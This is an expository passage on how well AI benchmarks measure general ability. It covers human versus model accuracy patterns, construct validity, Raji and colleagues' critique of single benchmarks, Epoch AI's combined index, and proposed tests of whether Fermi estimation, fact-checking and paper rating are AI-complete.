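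People have a different pattern of strengths from the models. They were right on 76% of the mathematical and rule-following questions and 84% of the visual ones in the set the researchers first considered. On the smaller final set, the models scored 98% and 83% respectively. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. It is therefore risky to infer that a model has one ability because it has another that usually accompanies it in people.

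Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it and at least three out of four people had solved the original version, so these results don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. People were right on 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, and the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. Nobody tested people for consistency, but if a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and made mistakes independently, they would get four in a row right only 68% of the time.

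### Construct validity

In psychology, a test's "construct validity" is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. A vocabulary test has high construct validity as a measure of vocabulary. Showing that it also measures intelligence takes further evidence, for example that its scores predict how well people learn unfamiliar things.

AI researchers often omit this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Zhu reports that only 53.4% of the benchmarks had any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

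In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early and broad case against measuring general ability with any single benchmark. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world and finds that the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

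Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks have the same problem, because each is a finite collection assembled for a particular purpose. Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of language tasks. Researchers treated these as measures of general vision and general language understanding, but the tasks were mostly the ones that were convenient to collect, rather than ones chosen systematically or from a theory of what those abilities consist of. Raji and colleagues think no dataset can adequately represent a general ability, so researchers should make narrower claims.

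Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a faulty answer key or leaked questions in any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks and places models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. These figures depend on the range of models compared, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

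Combining benchmarks works well for reducing the effect of errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but it can't make up for an ability that none of them tests. Thirty-nine text-only benchmarks are better than one, for example, but they still don't test whether a model can interpret images.

A stronger reply is that benchmark scores predict something outside the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to predict how well models would do as agents, which have to take many steps to complete a task. They fitted their formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted the performance of GPT-4. This is good evidence that the scores measured more than skill at those particular questions. But the result only links one kind of computer task to another, which falls far short of showing that a score on one task predicts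 success at everything.

Raji and colleagues' criticism applies fully to any fixed set of Fermi questions, political claims or research papers, but less to the open-ended versions of these tasks.

### Fermi estimation, fact-checking and paper ratings

Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues did not include any of the three tasks in their analyses, so the general factors they found provide no direct evidence about these tasks. Newer general-purpose models are better at fact-checking than older ones, but they are also better at almost everything else, so this improvement could come entirely from the trend over time.

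A direct test would give all three tasks to the same group of models, compare the scores with a general index built from other benchmarks, and repeat the comparison among models of similar age. It would need a fair number of models, because with 30, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.85. The comparison might not yet be possible for predicting preferences between research proposals, because if all the models score close to chance, their scores differ mainly by luck, which wouldn't correlate with the general index.

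Epoch AI suggests a similar way to tell the deep world from the contingent one, by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Private ratings of new papers would be a promising candidate, though developers could still train on similar ratings.

Correlation is also a rather blunt test of AI-completeness, because it gives two kinds of exception equal weight. Only systems that do very well on the task and badly elsewhere are evidence against the label, since a system that is bad at an AI-complete task could still be good at many other things. The small model that, after specialised training, came within two points of GPT-5.4 on several fact-checking datasets is probably one such system. Researchers who want to challenge the label should try to build more of them,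 since a sample of only general-purpose models won't include any.
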